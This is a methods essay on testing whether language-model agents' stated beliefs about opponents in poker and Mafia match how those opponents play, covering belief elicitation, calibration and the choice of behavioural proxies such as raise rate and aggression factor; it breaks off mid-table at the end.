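# Do language-model agents' beliefs about other players match how those players act? How to test it, and how to choose the behavioural measures

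## What is being tested

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model reads a situation, chooses an action and sees the result, usually many times over. Researchers often study these agents in games, partly because the software logs every move and can also log what an agent writes about the other players. They can then compare an agent's opinion of a player with what that player did. Much of this work uses poker, where players hide their cards and have to judge one another by their betting.

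In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, play poker against each other in twenty sessions of 100 hands. In half of the sessions, the agents could keep a file of notes between hands. Within the first seven hands, those agents typically began by labelling an opponent, for example as an "aggressive player".

Lin and Hou compared labels such as "aggressive" with how far the opponent departed from the table average. Of 56 labels, about 55% pointed in the right direction, a rate that guessing could easily produce. The more emphatic labels tended to go to the players who departed furthest from the average, with a rank correlation of 0.36, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical orderings. Lin and Hou take this as confirmation that the notes track real behaviour. But the correlation ignores the direction of the departure, so an emphatic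 label could raise it while pointing the wrong way. Whether the notes were accurate depends on which comparison is used, and that choice depends on what "aggressive" means in poker.

### Enough poker to follow the experiments

These experiments use Texas hold 'em. Each player receives two private cards. Up to five shared cards then appear face up: three together (the flop), a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river). Players bet before the flop and again after the flop, turn and river, which makes four betting rounds. Two players must make small forced bets, called the blinds, at the start of each hand so that there is always something to win.

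A player facing a bet can fold (give up the hand and any chips already put in), call (match the bet), or raise (increase the bet, so that the others must put in more chips to stay in). If there is no bet to face, a player can bet or check (pass the turn without betting). The hand ends when all but one of the players have folded, or at the showdown, where the remaining players turn over their cards and the best five-card hand wins the chips.

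A bluff is a bet or raise made with a weak hand in the hope that the others will fold. When it works, there is no showdown, so the other players normally never see the cards. The experimenter's log contains the cards, so an analyst can count bluffs that the other players could not have identified.

Poker players classify one another by whether they enter many hands (loose) or few (tight), and whether they tend to raise (aggressive) or call (passive). *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes these two axes in the usual way. A common measure of looseness is the entry rate, which is how often a player chooses to put money in before the flop, not counting the blinds. *Playing the Player* (2025) treats it as the main sign of looseness. A common measure of aggression is the aggression factor, which is the number of bets and raises divided by the number of calls.

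### What "aggressive" could mean

Each of these statistics can serve as a behavioural proxy, a number computed from a player's recorded actions that stands in for a trait. An analyst can't observe aggressiveness directly, so they might measure the share of decisions on which the player raises and compare that with the agent's opinion of how aggressive the player is.

Two reasonable measures of a word like "aggressive" can disagree. Suppose that, over 100 decisions each, one player folds 80 times, raises 16 times and calls 4 times, while another folds 30 times, raises 30 times and calls 40 times. The first player has the higher aggression factor (raises divided by calls), at 4 against 0.75, but the second has the higher raise rate, at 30% against 16%. An agent that calls the second player more aggressive is right by raise rate but wrong by aggression factor, and the word doesn't specify which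 measure to use.

Whether a player counts as aggressive also depends on whom it is compared with. *Identifying Player's Strategies in No Limit Texas Hold'em Poker* (2013) uses a fixed standard from an earlier thesis: a player with an aggression factor above 1 is aggressive, and one who folds at least 72% of hands is tight. Lin and Hou's note-keeping agents averaged aggression factors of 2.78 with poker advice in their instructions and 4.03 without it. The typical agent at those tables was therefore aggressive by the fixed standard, so the label did not help tell one agent from another. The standard is more useful when playing styles differ. *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) seated seven newer models together and measured aggression factors from 0.69 for Kimi K2 to 3.34 for Grok 4.

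The relative sense is probably more useful to an agent deciding whom to bluff. It is also easier to test, because an analyst only has to check whether the agent ranks its opponents correctly, without setting a threshold for "aggressive".

### A belief about somebody else

A second-person belief is something an agent states or records about another particular player's tendencies, hidden state or next action, such as "aggressive player". The same experiment may produce two other kinds of text that are easy to confuse with such beliefs. An agent may explain its own move ("I raised because my hand is strong"), or an outside judge, often another language model, may assess what the agent wrote ("this agent overrates how aggressive its opponent is").

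An agent's explanation of its own move and its belief about another player need different checks. An explanation is faithful if the reasons given are the ones that produced the move, and no log contains those reasons. A second-person belief is easier to test because it can be compared with the other player's recorded moves.

A judge's verdict is another opinion, and it may not be about accuracy. In *Poker Arena*, panels of three models scored how well each player read its opponents. Reasoning earned no points for mentioning no opponent, one for a generic mention, and two for naming a specific tendency and adjusting to it. The judges had the reasoning text, the betting round and the type of action, but not the opponent's record, so a specific, confident read could earn full marks even if it was false.

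Some second-person beliefs concern a player's role or suspicions rather than a tendency. In *MafiaScope*, Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev (2026) studied agents playing Mafia, a party game in which a secret minority tries to survive the majority's votes. They privately asked agents which role each player held, and could check the answers against the roles the game software had assigned. They also asked agents which players suspected them, but could check those answers only against what the other agents reported when asked in turn.

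A second-person belief here means the statement or the record, whether or not something inside the model corresponds to it. Karpov and colleagues caution that the answers are self-reports, which shift with the wording of the question and may not reflect the computation behind the agent's moves.

### Fit, forecast and use

Someone who says that an agent's beliefs "predict play" may have any of three questions in mind:

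1. Fit: does the belief match what the opponent has done so far?
2. Forecast: does it match what the opponent does afterwards?
3. Use: does it shape the agent's own moves?

Fit measures how well the agent's opinions of its opponents match the hands already played. The analyst computes a proxy for each opponent from those hands and checks whether the agent's opinions rank the opponents in the same order. If the software tells the agent how often each opponent raised, and the agent gives frequent raisers high scores for aggressiveness, the scores will agree with the raise rates even if the agent has done little more than copy them.

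Predicting how a player will act is harder than describing how they have acted. Suppose a cautious player happens to get strong cards for twenty hands and raises with most of them. "Aggressive" fits those twenty hands but is misleading about the next twenty. This mistake can show up only in held-out play, which is behaviour that neither the agent nor the analyst used to form the belief or choose the proxy.

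Evidence from outside games suggests that a model can identify a person's mental state but fail to predict what happens next. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with four-option multiple-choice questions about conversations between people, such as counselling sessions. Most models scored 80% or better at identifying a speaker's mental state from the dialogue. When they saw only a description of the mental state and had to pick how the conversation continued, most scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing, though Gemini 3 Pro reached about 83%. The forecasting task withheld the earlier conversation, which a poker agent would normally have in some form, so the gap need not be as large in poker.

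Use is whether the agent acts on its forecast of the opponent's moves. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) had language models play 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. If the opponent always plays Rock, the best reply is always Paper, which earns one point a round. Llama 2 70B Chat, an open model from 2023, predicted the opponent's move correctly 92% of the time, yet it fell 0.86 points a round short of the best possible score, not much better than choosing at random. If it had played the best reply to its own predictions, it would have fallen only 0.12 short. Riemer and colleagues call the ability to predict others "literal" theory of mind and the ability to adapt to them "functional" theory of mind. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also calls the mismatch the "knowing-doing gap". The models are old,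 so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but the experiment separates forecast from use about as cleanly as possible.

In poker the best reply is rarely so obvious, and a sensible move is weak evidence that the agent acted on its belief, because it might have made the move for some other reason. A better test is to change the recorded belief, leave the rest of the prompt alone, and see whether the action changes. Language models often give different answers to an identical prompt, so the comparison also needs a rerun baseline, which is how often the action changes when the same prompt is run again.

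A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to the others. For example, an agent that mistakes a tight player for a habitual bluffer and keeps calling that player's raises is acting on its belief, but the belief does not match how the player behaves. Karpov and colleagues point out that a game lost through a wrong belief needs a different fix from a game lost through a poor decision after a correct belief.

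### Theory of mind and its orders

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs and intentions to others, and to use them to predict or influence behaviour. "I think that you will fold because you believe you are beaten" is first-order theory of mind, because it attributes a belief to you. "I think that you think I am bluffing" is second-order, because it concerns your view of my mind. *What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?* (Ghosh, Heifetz and colleagues, 2017) describes second-order theory of mind as reasoning about how others reason about beliefs and goals.

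The forecast "I think that you will fold" may involve no theory of mind. In *Reading wild minds*, Devaine, San-Galli and colleagues (2017) had apes, monkeys and lemurs guess which of a keeper's hands held a piece of fruit, while a computer algorithm told the keeper where to hide it. One algorithm, 0-ToM, predicted the animal's next choice only from how often it had chosen each side, and hid the fruit on the side it had chosen less often. Another, 1-ToM, also predicted the next choice, but did so by modelling the animal as a player with simple beliefs and desires who was trying to predict the keeper.

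By that standard, the note "aggressive player" is ambiguous evidence. Lin and Hou graded their agents' notes on a scale from 0 to 5. A frequency such as "folds 30%" counts as level 1, a trait label such as "aggressive player" as level 2, and a note about what the opponent thinks of the agent as level 5. A program that only counts raises could produce notes at levels 1 and 2.

### The running example: TriEx

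*TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects all three kinds of text at the same poker tables. Before each move, the agent writes a short explanation of it. After each hand, the agent updates its profile of each opponent, using a summary of that player's statistics. Language-model auditors and a rule-based checker later assess what the agent wrote.

The profile expresses a second-person belief as numbers. It scores five traits from 0 to 1: risk tolerance, aggressiveness, bluff frequency, calling-station tendency (how much the player tends to call almost anything and seldom raise) and showdown propensity (how willing the player is to stay in until the cards are turned over). Some of these traits are closer to countable behaviour than others. Raises and showdowns can be counted from the log, but risk tolerance has to be interpreted, because a large raise and a stubborn call both put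 chips at risk. The agent is shown its current profiles whenever it chooses a move, so it could use them.

Six models took the agents' seats: GPT-4.1-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, Grok-3-Mini, Qwen3-32B and Llama-4-Maverick. All date from 2025, several are the small versions in their families, and none is close to the strongest models of December 2026. They played alongside five fixed-strategy players, programs whose policies the experimenters wrote and never changed:

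| Fixed-strategy player | How it plays |
|---|---|
| Loose-passive | Enters many hands, calls often, seldom raises |
| Loose-aggressive | Enters many hands and raises often |
| Maniac | Bets and raises heavily with strong and weak cards alike |
| Tight-passive | Enters few hands and avoids raising |
| Tight-aggressive | Enters few hands but bets them forcefully |

The experiment ran for 50 matches of 30 hands each. Every player began each match with 3,000 chips, and the blinds were 5 and 10. The software hid the players' identities, so agents could not tell whether an opponent was a language model or a program, and they kept profiles of both in the same way.

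The test checks agents' profiles of other players only against the play of the fixed-strategy programs. A language model may change its play as it adapts to the table, so a profile of it that looks wrong may only be out of date. The programs, such as the maniac, keep the same strategy from the first hand to the last. Using only the programs makes the sample small, with five players to rank for each agent and trait.

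## Getting the belief out of the agent

Wang and colleagues had each agent express its opinions as scores from 0 to 1, so an analyst can rank the opponents and compare the ranking with how they played. In other experiments, agents wrote notes, ranked suspects or gave probabilities. The format limits what an analyst can test. A ranking does not show how sure the agent was, and a note such as "aggressive player" does not give the probability that the player will raise next.

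### Scores, notes, rankings and probabilities

A trait score has no unit, so a score of 0.7 for aggressiveness doesn't mean that the player raises 70% of the time, and two models may give different scores to the same level of aggressiveness. An analyst can test whether the scores rank the opponents correctly, and can track how the scores change over time, but can't judge whether any single score is right.

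When an agent writes free-text notes, nobody tells it which traits to look for, so if it writes that a player "gives up whenever the river is a heart", it came up with that pattern itself. A missing remark is harder to interpret, because the agent may have noticed something and not thought it worth writing down. Someone also has to turn the words into data, as Lin and Hou did with their 56 labels, and whether "pushy" counts as "aggressive" can change the result. Whoever does this coding should not know how the players played.

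A ranking of the opponents avoids the problem of units and can be used directly in a rank correlation. But it forces the agent to put somebody first even when it has no opinion, and its choice may then depend on the layout of the prompt. *Leveraging Word Guessing Games to Assess the Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2023) shows this with agents of the GPT-3.5 generation, which had to vote for the player they suspected of being a spy. In one test every player said only a row of dots, so the agents had no evidence to go on. The first name on the list of three options still drew 43.4% of the votes, the second 6.6% and the third 50%. Players who spoke early also drew more votes than players who spoke late. Current models may be less sensitive to these order effects, but shuffling the names for every question takes little effort. Letting the agent answer "no opinion" also helps.

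Probabilities are the easiest to check against facts. If an agent gives a player a 60% chance of folding, 30% of calling and 10% of raising, the log shows what the player then did. An analyst can check probabilities about a hidden state, such as a player's secret role, in the same way. One forecast proves little, since events with a 10% chance do happen, but over several hundred forecasts an analyst can see whether the things the agent rated at 60% turned out to be true about 60% of the time. An analyst can also rank the opponents by their forecast chance of raising, but couldn't recover the probabilities from a ranking alone. If there is room for only one question, the probability of each possible next action is probably the best thing to ask for, unless the study is about the trait itself.

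### When to ask, and where the answer goes

The agent can state its belief in the same response as its move. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) used this method in a chess variant with a hidden piece. The belief and the move come from the same run of the model and rest on the same information. However, a language model writes its response in order, and everything it has written so far is input for the rest, so stating the belief first can shape the move. If the belief comes after the move, it can be a justification produced to fit the move. Wang and colleagues' agents wrote their explanations first, including whether the opponent seemed a low, medium or high risk, and gave the move last.

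Asking for beliefs in a separate request lets the experimenter choose when to ask and use a longer form. It then matters whether the agent sees its answer again. In TriEx it does, because every later decision prompt includes the agent's current profiles of its opponents. This helps test whether agents act on their beliefs, since the experimenter can edit a profile and see whether the agent's play changes. But agents that are shown these profiles when they decide may play differently from agents that aren't.

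In the third arrangement, the software copies the agent's conversation, adds the question to the copy, stores the answer and deletes the copy. The game continues from the original, so the question can't influence play. However, the belief comes from a different run of the model from the one that chose the move, and Joshi leaves open which arrangement better captures the belief behind a move. For testing accuracy, the copy seems safer.

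The timing of the question can matter as much as the arrangement. In one set of Mafia games, Karpov and colleagues found that an agent's top suspect matched its vote 64.9% of the time when they asked before the vote, and 95.1% when they asked afterwards. The second figure is weak evidence that the belief guided the vote, because an agent that has just voted for a player can name the same player again. Similarly, a profile written at the end of a poker hand already reflects that hand, so a test of its forecasts has to start with the next one.

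### MafiaScope

MafiaScope, a system that Karpov and colleagues built and described in July 2026, privately questions a copy of each living agent after every public message. In one question, the copy ranks the other players from most to least suspicious. In another, it gives each player's role, or "Unknown", with a confidence from 0 to 100. The agents in the main experiments ran on DeepSeek, through a service name that does not identify the exact version of the model.

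The table shows how accurate the agents on the villagers' side were in 32 games. The chance figures are what they would have scored by dealing out the surviving players' roles at random.

| Round | Answers of "Unknown" | Correct, when the agent named a role | Correct by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.9% | 47.6% | 41.3% |
| 1 | 23.1% | 42.4% | 43.0% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 58.4% | 45.1% |
| 3 | 0.0% | 75.4% | 43.4% |

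In round 1 the agents became far more willing to name roles but did no better than chance. They improved after that, though the last row rests on only 77 assessments from the few games that lasted that long. Karpov and colleagues also warn that the task gets easier as the game goes on, because eliminations reveal roles. The software also included each agent's previous assessment in the next question, which could make the agent more confident in a guess without new evidence. Agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, did not improve in this way. Over 100 games they identified between 21% and 29% of the living Mafia players in each round, which was never better than chance.

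The agents' stated confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the 32 games, accuracy stayed between 43% and 46% for stated confidences of 20 to 39, 40 to 59 and 60 to 79. It rose to 54.6% for confidences of 80 to 99, still far below what the agents claimed. Results were similar in a separate batch of 30 games in Russian, where answers with a stated confidence of 80 or more had an average confidence of 89.6% and an accuracy of 61.4%. An analyst who discards the low-confidence answers therefore can't assume the rest are reliable.

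Agents also predicted that other players suspected them more often than those players reported. In the 30-game batch, agents predicted suspicion 1,105 times, while the other players' answers showed it 420 times, a ratio of 2.63. An earlier analysis found ratios between 1.53 and 1.74 in three sets of games. Agents overpredicted suspicion in every case, but the size of the gap seems to depend on what counts as suspicion.

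Karpov and colleagues also tested how stable the answers were by asking the same question five times at each of 40 frozen game moments. The top suspect changed from one asking to another 34.8% of the time. Joshi cites this figure, which has a wide 95% confidence interval (23.9% to 47.1%). In a separate check on nine saved moments, 42 of 90 pairs of answers (46.7%) disagreed.

During play, the top suspect changed from one step to the next 48.7% of the time. Karpov and colleagues conclude that about 70% of these changes are randomness in the model's output. The estimate is rough, since it simply divides one rate by the other, but counting every switch as a change of mind would clearly be misleading. The randomness was greatest in round 0, when repeating the question changed the answer 65% of the time, compared with 21% in round 1. The agents had almost no evidence in round 0, so their first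 choice was close to arbitrary.

A single answer about each opponent is partly noise, which tends to weaken any correlation with behaviour. It is better to ask five times and average the answers. Repeating the question also shows whether the agent has an opinion at all, since an agent that names a different player each time probably has none.

Two questions about the same player can also get inconsistent answers. In one demonstration game, an agent called Bailey changed its top suspect from Logan to Gray after Finley criticised Gray. Asked separately about roles, Bailey still labelled Gray a Villager, and its confidence in that label fell only from 80 to 75. Bailey later voted for Gray. The switch could be noise, but this is less likely because five of the six living agents had Gray as their top suspect by then.

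If both answers are probabilities, they conflict. Two of the five other living players, Logan and Finley, were Mafia. An agent that knew there were two should have given the five an average chance of 40% of being Mafia. Gray, with at most 25%, would then be below average and could not be the most likely to be Mafia. Perhaps the model used "suspicious" in another sense, such as behaving oddly. Either way, an experimenter who had asked only about roles would have seen almost no change in the answers before the vote, and one who had asked only for a ranking would have concluded that Bailey thought Gray was Mafia. It is safer to decide before the experiment which answer will count as the belief.

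Some answers are unusable because they hit a length limit. In the 30-game batch, a limit of 400 tokens (word fragments) per answer cut off 73% of the role assessments, though the software could repair many of them. The problem disappeared with a limit of 960 tokens. Long answers about many players are the most likely to be cut off, so the losses may not be random.

### Does asking change how the agent plays?

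Karpov and colleagues compared 120 games in which they questioned copies of the agents with 120 games without questions. The games were about equally long, and the Mafia won 84 with questions and 89 without. That difference of 4.2 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 15.3 points fewer Mafia wins with questions to 7.1 points more, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. But a question put to a copy has no obvious way to affect play unless the software leaks it into the playing agent's context, and a search of 113,794 messages in those contexts found no trace of the questions. Because the questions went to copies, the result doesn't carry over to designs in which the agent sees its own answers.

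For those designs, the closest evidence comes from people. Economists often ask participants in their experiments what they expect another player to do, and people can't forget the question afterwards. *Belief Elicitation in the Laboratory* (Schotter and Trevino, 2014), a survey of this work, concludes that people generally act on the beliefs they state and that asking does not seem too intrusive. But in three experiments where people decided how much to pay into a shared fund, asking for their beliefs lowered payments in one, raised them in another and made no difference in the third. Where asking does change behaviour, it may mainly be because it makes people think about the other player earlier than they otherwise would.

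Asking language models for their beliefs could plausibly change how they play, too. From a prompt that asks for five traits after every hand, an agent can infer that opponents differ and that the differences matter. To test for this effect, researchers can run matched games with and without the request and compare how the agents play, including how often they raise and call, because win rates alone can miss changes in play.

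Economists also use scoring rules, which are payment formulas designed so that a person does best by reporting their true belief. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested a leading one, the binarized scoring rule. Participants reported the probability, q, that a randomly chosen urn was red. They then had a chance of 1 − (1 − q)² of winning $8 if it was red, and a chance of 1 − q² if it was blue. If the true probability is p, the overall chance of winning is

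p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when q equals p. If the true probability is 80%, an honest report gives an 84% chance of winning, and a report of 70% gives 83%.

The participants knew the true probability, so Danz and colleagues could see who misreported it. Those who saw the numerical incentives gave more false reports than those who did not, and their errors leaned towards 50%. Shading a report probably looked worthwhile because, as in the example, moving from 80% to 70% loses five percentage points if the urn is red but gains fifteen if it is blue. The working-paper version, *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), reports error rates above 40% with transparent incentives, and only 15% of participants told the truth consistently. The distortion can change a study's conclusions. When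 Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, men were more overconfident than women if nobody saw the numerical incentives, but the gap disappeared if everybody did.

Language models aren't paid for accurate answers, but an experimenter could put a scoring formula in the prompt and promise points. We don't know whether models would then shade their answers towards 50%, as people do. Until someone has tested this on the model being studied, it seems wiser to ask for the probability without mentioning a scoring rule, and to apply the rule only in the analysis. A uniform pull towards 50% would keep the opponents in the same order, so it would barely affect a rank correlation, but it would ruin a test of whether events rated at 80% happen 80% of the time.

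### What the agent saw before it answered

An agent may know that a player raises often because it has watched the player raise, or because the software has supplied that information. The profiling prompt in TriEx is closer to the second case. It describes the task as analysing an opponent from "observed long-term statistics" and includes a summary of that opponent's behaviour. Wang and colleagues describe the step as mapping aggregated statistics onto traits.

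Comparing the agent's scores with statistics later is partly circular, because the agent can produce agreement just by copying from the summary. An agent that gives frequent raisers high scores for aggression connects "aggressive" with raising, which is some evidence that it understands the word, but it may still be unable to work out who is aggressive from a sequence of bets.

For two of the five traits, the prompt also hints at the right statistic. It links calling-station tendency to a lot of calling relative to raising after the flop, and showdown propensity to many showdowns relative to hands seen. If the scores for these traits agree with those statistics, the agent may only have followed instructions. The prompt contains no such hint for aggressiveness, bluff frequency or risk tolerance, so agreement on those traits is somewhat more informative.

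The software also lets a score rise or fall by at most 0.05 per hand, and the prompt instructs the agent to concentrate on the direction of change. Suppose two players both start at 0.5, and without the limit the agent would score the maniac 0.9 and the loose-aggressive player 0.7. Both recorded scores rise together to 0.7 over the first four hands, so the profiles show a tie that doesn't match the agent's belief. The maniac moves ahead only from the fifth hand and reaches 0.9 after the eighth. The limit stops one strange hand from overturning a profile, but it also makes the recorded belief depend on both the model and the software. A slow, smooth path towards the right order may therefore reflect the limit more than how the agent learns.

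None of this makes the profiles worthless. An agent given good statistics can still misread them, and a profile built from a summary may be exactly what a practical poker agent needs. But a claim that agents infer other players' tendencies from watching them play needs a different design:

1. Give the agent the hands themselves: who acted, in what order, for how much, and which cards the players turned over. Leave out all rates and totals.
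2. Define each trait in ordinary words, for example "how readily this player puts pressure on others", without naming a statistic that it should match.
3. Ask on a copy of the conversation, several times, with the players in a different order each time. Keep every raw answer and put no limit on how far the scores can move.
4. Fix the belief after a set number of hands, say 20, and compute the behavioural proxies only from later hands.
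5. For comparison, ask the same model about the same hands with the statistical summary added, and score a simple program that only counts raises.

Held-out play alone can't rule out copying. A fixed-strategy player keeps raising at about the same rate, so a raise rate copied from a summary of the first 20 hands will also fit the next 20 fairly well. Giving the agent raw histories instead of a summary rules out copying, and testing its beliefs on later hands guards against those that fit only a lucky run of cards. An agent that reads the histories may only count actions. That would still be learning from play, and comparing the agent with the counting program would show whether it did more.

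Another check is to swap two players' names throughout the history and ask the agent again. If the agent bases its opinions on how the players acted, its opinions of the two names should swap too.

### Stated, decoded and inferred beliefs

Besides asking an agent what it believes, researchers can look for a belief in the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes while it processes a text. They collect activations from many games and train a simple classifier to predict, for example, whether the opponent is bluffing. If the classifier succeeds on new games, the activations contain information about bluffing. They may contain it even when the agent's stated belief is wrong, and the agent may never use it. The method also requires access to the activations, which companies do not normally give to users of models such as GPT-4.1-mini or Grok-3-Mini.

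A third approach, common in economics, infers beliefs from choices. The analyst assumes a rule by which a player forms beliefs and a rule by which the player acts on them, then finds the version of these rules that best fits the player's moves. For example, the player might expect each action in proportion to how often the opponent has used it, with a move from k rounds before the latest weighted by γᵏ. All rounds count equally when γ is 1, and only the latest counts when γ is 0. Suppose an opponent in Rock, Paper, Scissors has played Rock, Rock and then Paper. A player whose γ is 1 expects Rock and answers with Paper, while one whose γ is 0 expects Paper and answers with Scissors. If the player chooses Scissors, the analyst concludes that the player attends mostly to recent moves.

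The conclusion is reliable only if the assumed rules are right. A player that was working through Scissors, Paper and Rock in turn would also have played Scissors in the fourth round, and the fitted model would assign it a belief it never held. Because this method infers the belief from the player's moves, those moves can't also show whether the player acts on its beliefs. Testing that requires a separate measure of the belief, which is a good reason to ask the player for it even though the answers are noisy.

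## Choosing the opponents and the behavioural proxies

To check an agent's stated belief about another player, the analyst compares it with a statistic from that player's record. The result depends on which statistic represents each trait and which players the agent has to judge. A poor choice of either can make an accurate belief look wrong or a vague one look accurate.

### The usual statistics

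| Proxy | Formula |
|---|---|
| Entry rate | Hands in which the player chose to put chips in before the flop ÷ hands dealt to the player |
| Pre-flop raise rate | Hands in which the player raised before the flop ÷ hands dealt to the player |
| Raise rate | Bets and raises ÷ all decisions |
| Aggression factor | Bets and raises ÷ calls |
| Fold rate | Folds ÷ decisions at which the player faced a bet |
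| Bluff attempt rate | Bets and raises after the flop with a weak hand ÷ all bets and raises after the flop |
| Showdown rate | Showdowns reached ÷ flops seen |

Most of these measures have more than one definition, so researchers need to state which one they used. The guide *Poker Statistics* computes the aggression factor only from play after the flop, while Singla and colleagues define it without that restriction. The factor is undefined for a player who never calls, and it can change sharply in short records. For example, six raises and two calls give 3, and one more call lowers it to 2. In *Aggression Frequency vs. Aggression Factor*, Hwang (2011) prefers the aggression frequency for profiling opponents during a game. The glossary *players indicators* defines this as bets and raises divided by the total of bets, raises, calls and folds. It lies between 0 and 1 and differs from the raise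 rate only by excluding checks.

To count bluffs, an analyst has to define a weak hand. Singla and colleagues estimated each hand's chance of winning by simulating the cards still to come. They counted a bet or raise after the flop as a bluff attempt if that chance was below 35%. They also had a language model judge from the agent's reasoning whether the agent knew its hand was weak. Fixed-strategy players write no reasoning, so the analyst can judge their bluffs only by the strength of their cards.

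The game software can distort a count too. The poker engine that Wang and colleagues used for TriEx offers only three actions (fold, call and raise), and it treats a check as a call of zero chips. A player who raises 20 times, calls 10 bets and checks 30 times has an aggression factor of 2, but it drops to 0.5 if the analyst counts the checks as calls.

### Matching traits to statistics

The raise rate should be a suitable measure of aggressiveness, since players whom the agent scores as more aggressive should bet and raise more often. The pre-flop raise rate and the aggression factor are reasonable alternatives. The three measures can rank the same players differently, but all count raises in the numerator, so a player who never bets or raises comes last on each.

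Bluff frequency should rise with the bluff attempt rate, but "frequency" could mean the share of hands in which a player bluffs or the share of the player's bets and raises that are bluffs. Suppose that over 300 hands one player bets or raises 120 times after the flop, 36 of them with weak hands, and another does so 20 times, 8 of them with weak hands. The first player bluffs in up to 12% of hands and the second in less than 3%, but bluffs make up 40% of the second player's bets and raises, against 30% of the first player's. The question to the agent should specify which meaning is intended.

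An agent normally can't tell that a successful bluff was a bluff, though the analyst can. *Game Arena* (2026), a two-player poker competition between models, avoided this problem by revealing both players' cards after every hand. In TriEx, DeepSeek-V3.2's scores for players' bluff frequency had a perfect negative correlation with one statistic, their bluff success rate. The players whose bluffs succeeded least often got the highest scores, possibly because failed bluffs are the visible ones. The opposite result would have been just as easy to explain, so the expected sign of the correlation has to be fixed in advance.

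Calling-station tendency should fall as the post-flop aggression factor rises, because calls are the denominator of that ratio. But the ratio leaves out folds, so a player who folds nearly everything and calls the rest has the same aggression factor as one who calls everything. If the question describes a player who "calls almost anything", the share of bets the player calls is a better proxy. For TriEx, the aggression factor is the right choice because the prompt contains a hint about it.

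Showdown propensity should rise with the showdown rate, measured per flop seen rather than per hand to separate willingness to stay in from willingness to enter. Suppose that over 100 hands a loose player sees 60 flops and reaches 18 showdowns, while a tight player sees 20 flops and reaches 8. The loose player has the higher rate per hand (18% against 8%), but the tight player has the higher rate per flop (40% against 30%). Even the per-flop rate has a limitation. A showdown needs at least two players, so a maniac whose raises drive everyone out will reach few showdowns, however willing he is to stay in.

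Fold rate, with its sign reversed, would be a plausible substitute. It was the statistic that best matched the showdown scores of two of the six TriEx models, but in opposite directions. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite gave higher scores to players who folded less, and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave higher scores to players who folded more. DeepSeek's scores may reflect the idea that a tight player who sees a flop has a good hand and will stay to the end, or they may be wrong.

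Risk tolerance is the hardest trait to match. A player takes risks by entering many hands, by refusing to fold, by raising, or by putting a large share of their chips into one pot. Each of these is a defensible proxy, and they disagree about ordinary players. The rates below are invented, for one player of each TriEx type:

| Player (invented rates) | Entry rate | Raise rate | Bluff attempt rate | Showdown rate |
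|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maniac | 85% | 50% | 45% | 32% |
| Loose-aggressive | 60% | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| Loose-passive | 55% | 8% | 5% | 40% |
| Tight-aggressive | 20% | 15% | 25% | 25% |
| Tight-passive | 15% | 4% | 10% | 28% |

The loose-passive player is more risk-tolerant than the tight-aggressive one if risk tolerance is measured by entry rate, but less risk-tolerant if it is measured by raise rate. Most people would readily say that the tight-aggressive player is more aggressive, though.

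The TriEx results are consistent with this difference. For each model and trait, Wang and colleagues report the statistic that best matched the scores. For aggressiveness, it was the raise rate in four models and a low fold rate in two. For risk tolerance, it was a low fold rate in three, the entry rate in two and the raise rate in one. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models attach different meanings to risk. That is plausible, but with only five players to rank, chance could easily determine which statistic matches best. If the models do differ, testing them all against one proxy will penalise some for using the word in another reasonable sense. It would be fairer to define risk tolerance in the question.

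Some statistics measure nearly the same thing. In *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), six models played one another at poker. GPT-5-mini had an entry rate of 23.7% and a fold rate of 71.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had 9.0% and 90.5%. Each model's two rates add up to nearly 100%, so checking a belief against both is little more than one test. *Interactive Benchmarks* also describes GPT-5-mini's profile as "higher-aggression", although the paper's core statistics include a measure of looseness but no raise rate.

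### Broad beliefs need broad measures

Psychologists faced a similar problem when they tested whether people's attitudes match their behaviour. In *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, a review of this research, Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) describe both attitudes and behaviour by their target, action, context and time. They found strong relations only when the attitude and the behaviour corresponded closely in at least target and action.

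A general attitude therefore needs a general measure of behaviour. In the field experiment *Increasing Attitude-Behavior Correspondence by Broadening the Scope of the Behavioral Measure*, researchers measured the environmental attitudes of 44 residents of a town, then offered them chances to take part in environmental activities over the next eight months. The residents' attitudes had an average correlation of only 0.29 with taking part in a single activity, but they predicted a combined index of the activities better.

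Combining helps because each act also has causes unrelated to the attitude, such as being busy that day, and these partly cancel out. If k acts each correlate r with the attitude and c with one another, their average correlates

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)c)

with the attitude. With r at 0.29, and supposing ten acts with c at 0.2, the result is about 0.55.

To test a poker agent's scores for other players' aggressiveness, an analyst could rank those players by pre-flop raise rate, by bets and raises after the flop, and by how often they re-raise, then average the three ranks. Every measure in the average must reflect aggressiveness. Adding the entry rate would make the index partly a measure of looseness.

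A belief about a specific situation should be tested with a measure of behaviour in that situation. One of Lin and Hou's agents noted that an opponent called Doyle "folds to aggression on the turn". The matching statistic is how often Doyle folds when facing a bet on the turn, because Doyle's overall fold rate could be low even if the note is right.

### One impression can match everything

Suppose an agent judges players only by how active they seem. It ranks the five invented players, from most to least active, as maniac, loose-aggressive, loose-passive, tight-aggressive and tight-passive, and uses this order for every trait. The table shows how its scores would correlate with the invented rates above. The correlations between each trait and its own proxy are in bold.

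| Agent's score for (invented data) | Raise rate | Entry rate | Bluff attempt rate | Showdown rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressiveness | **0.9** | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
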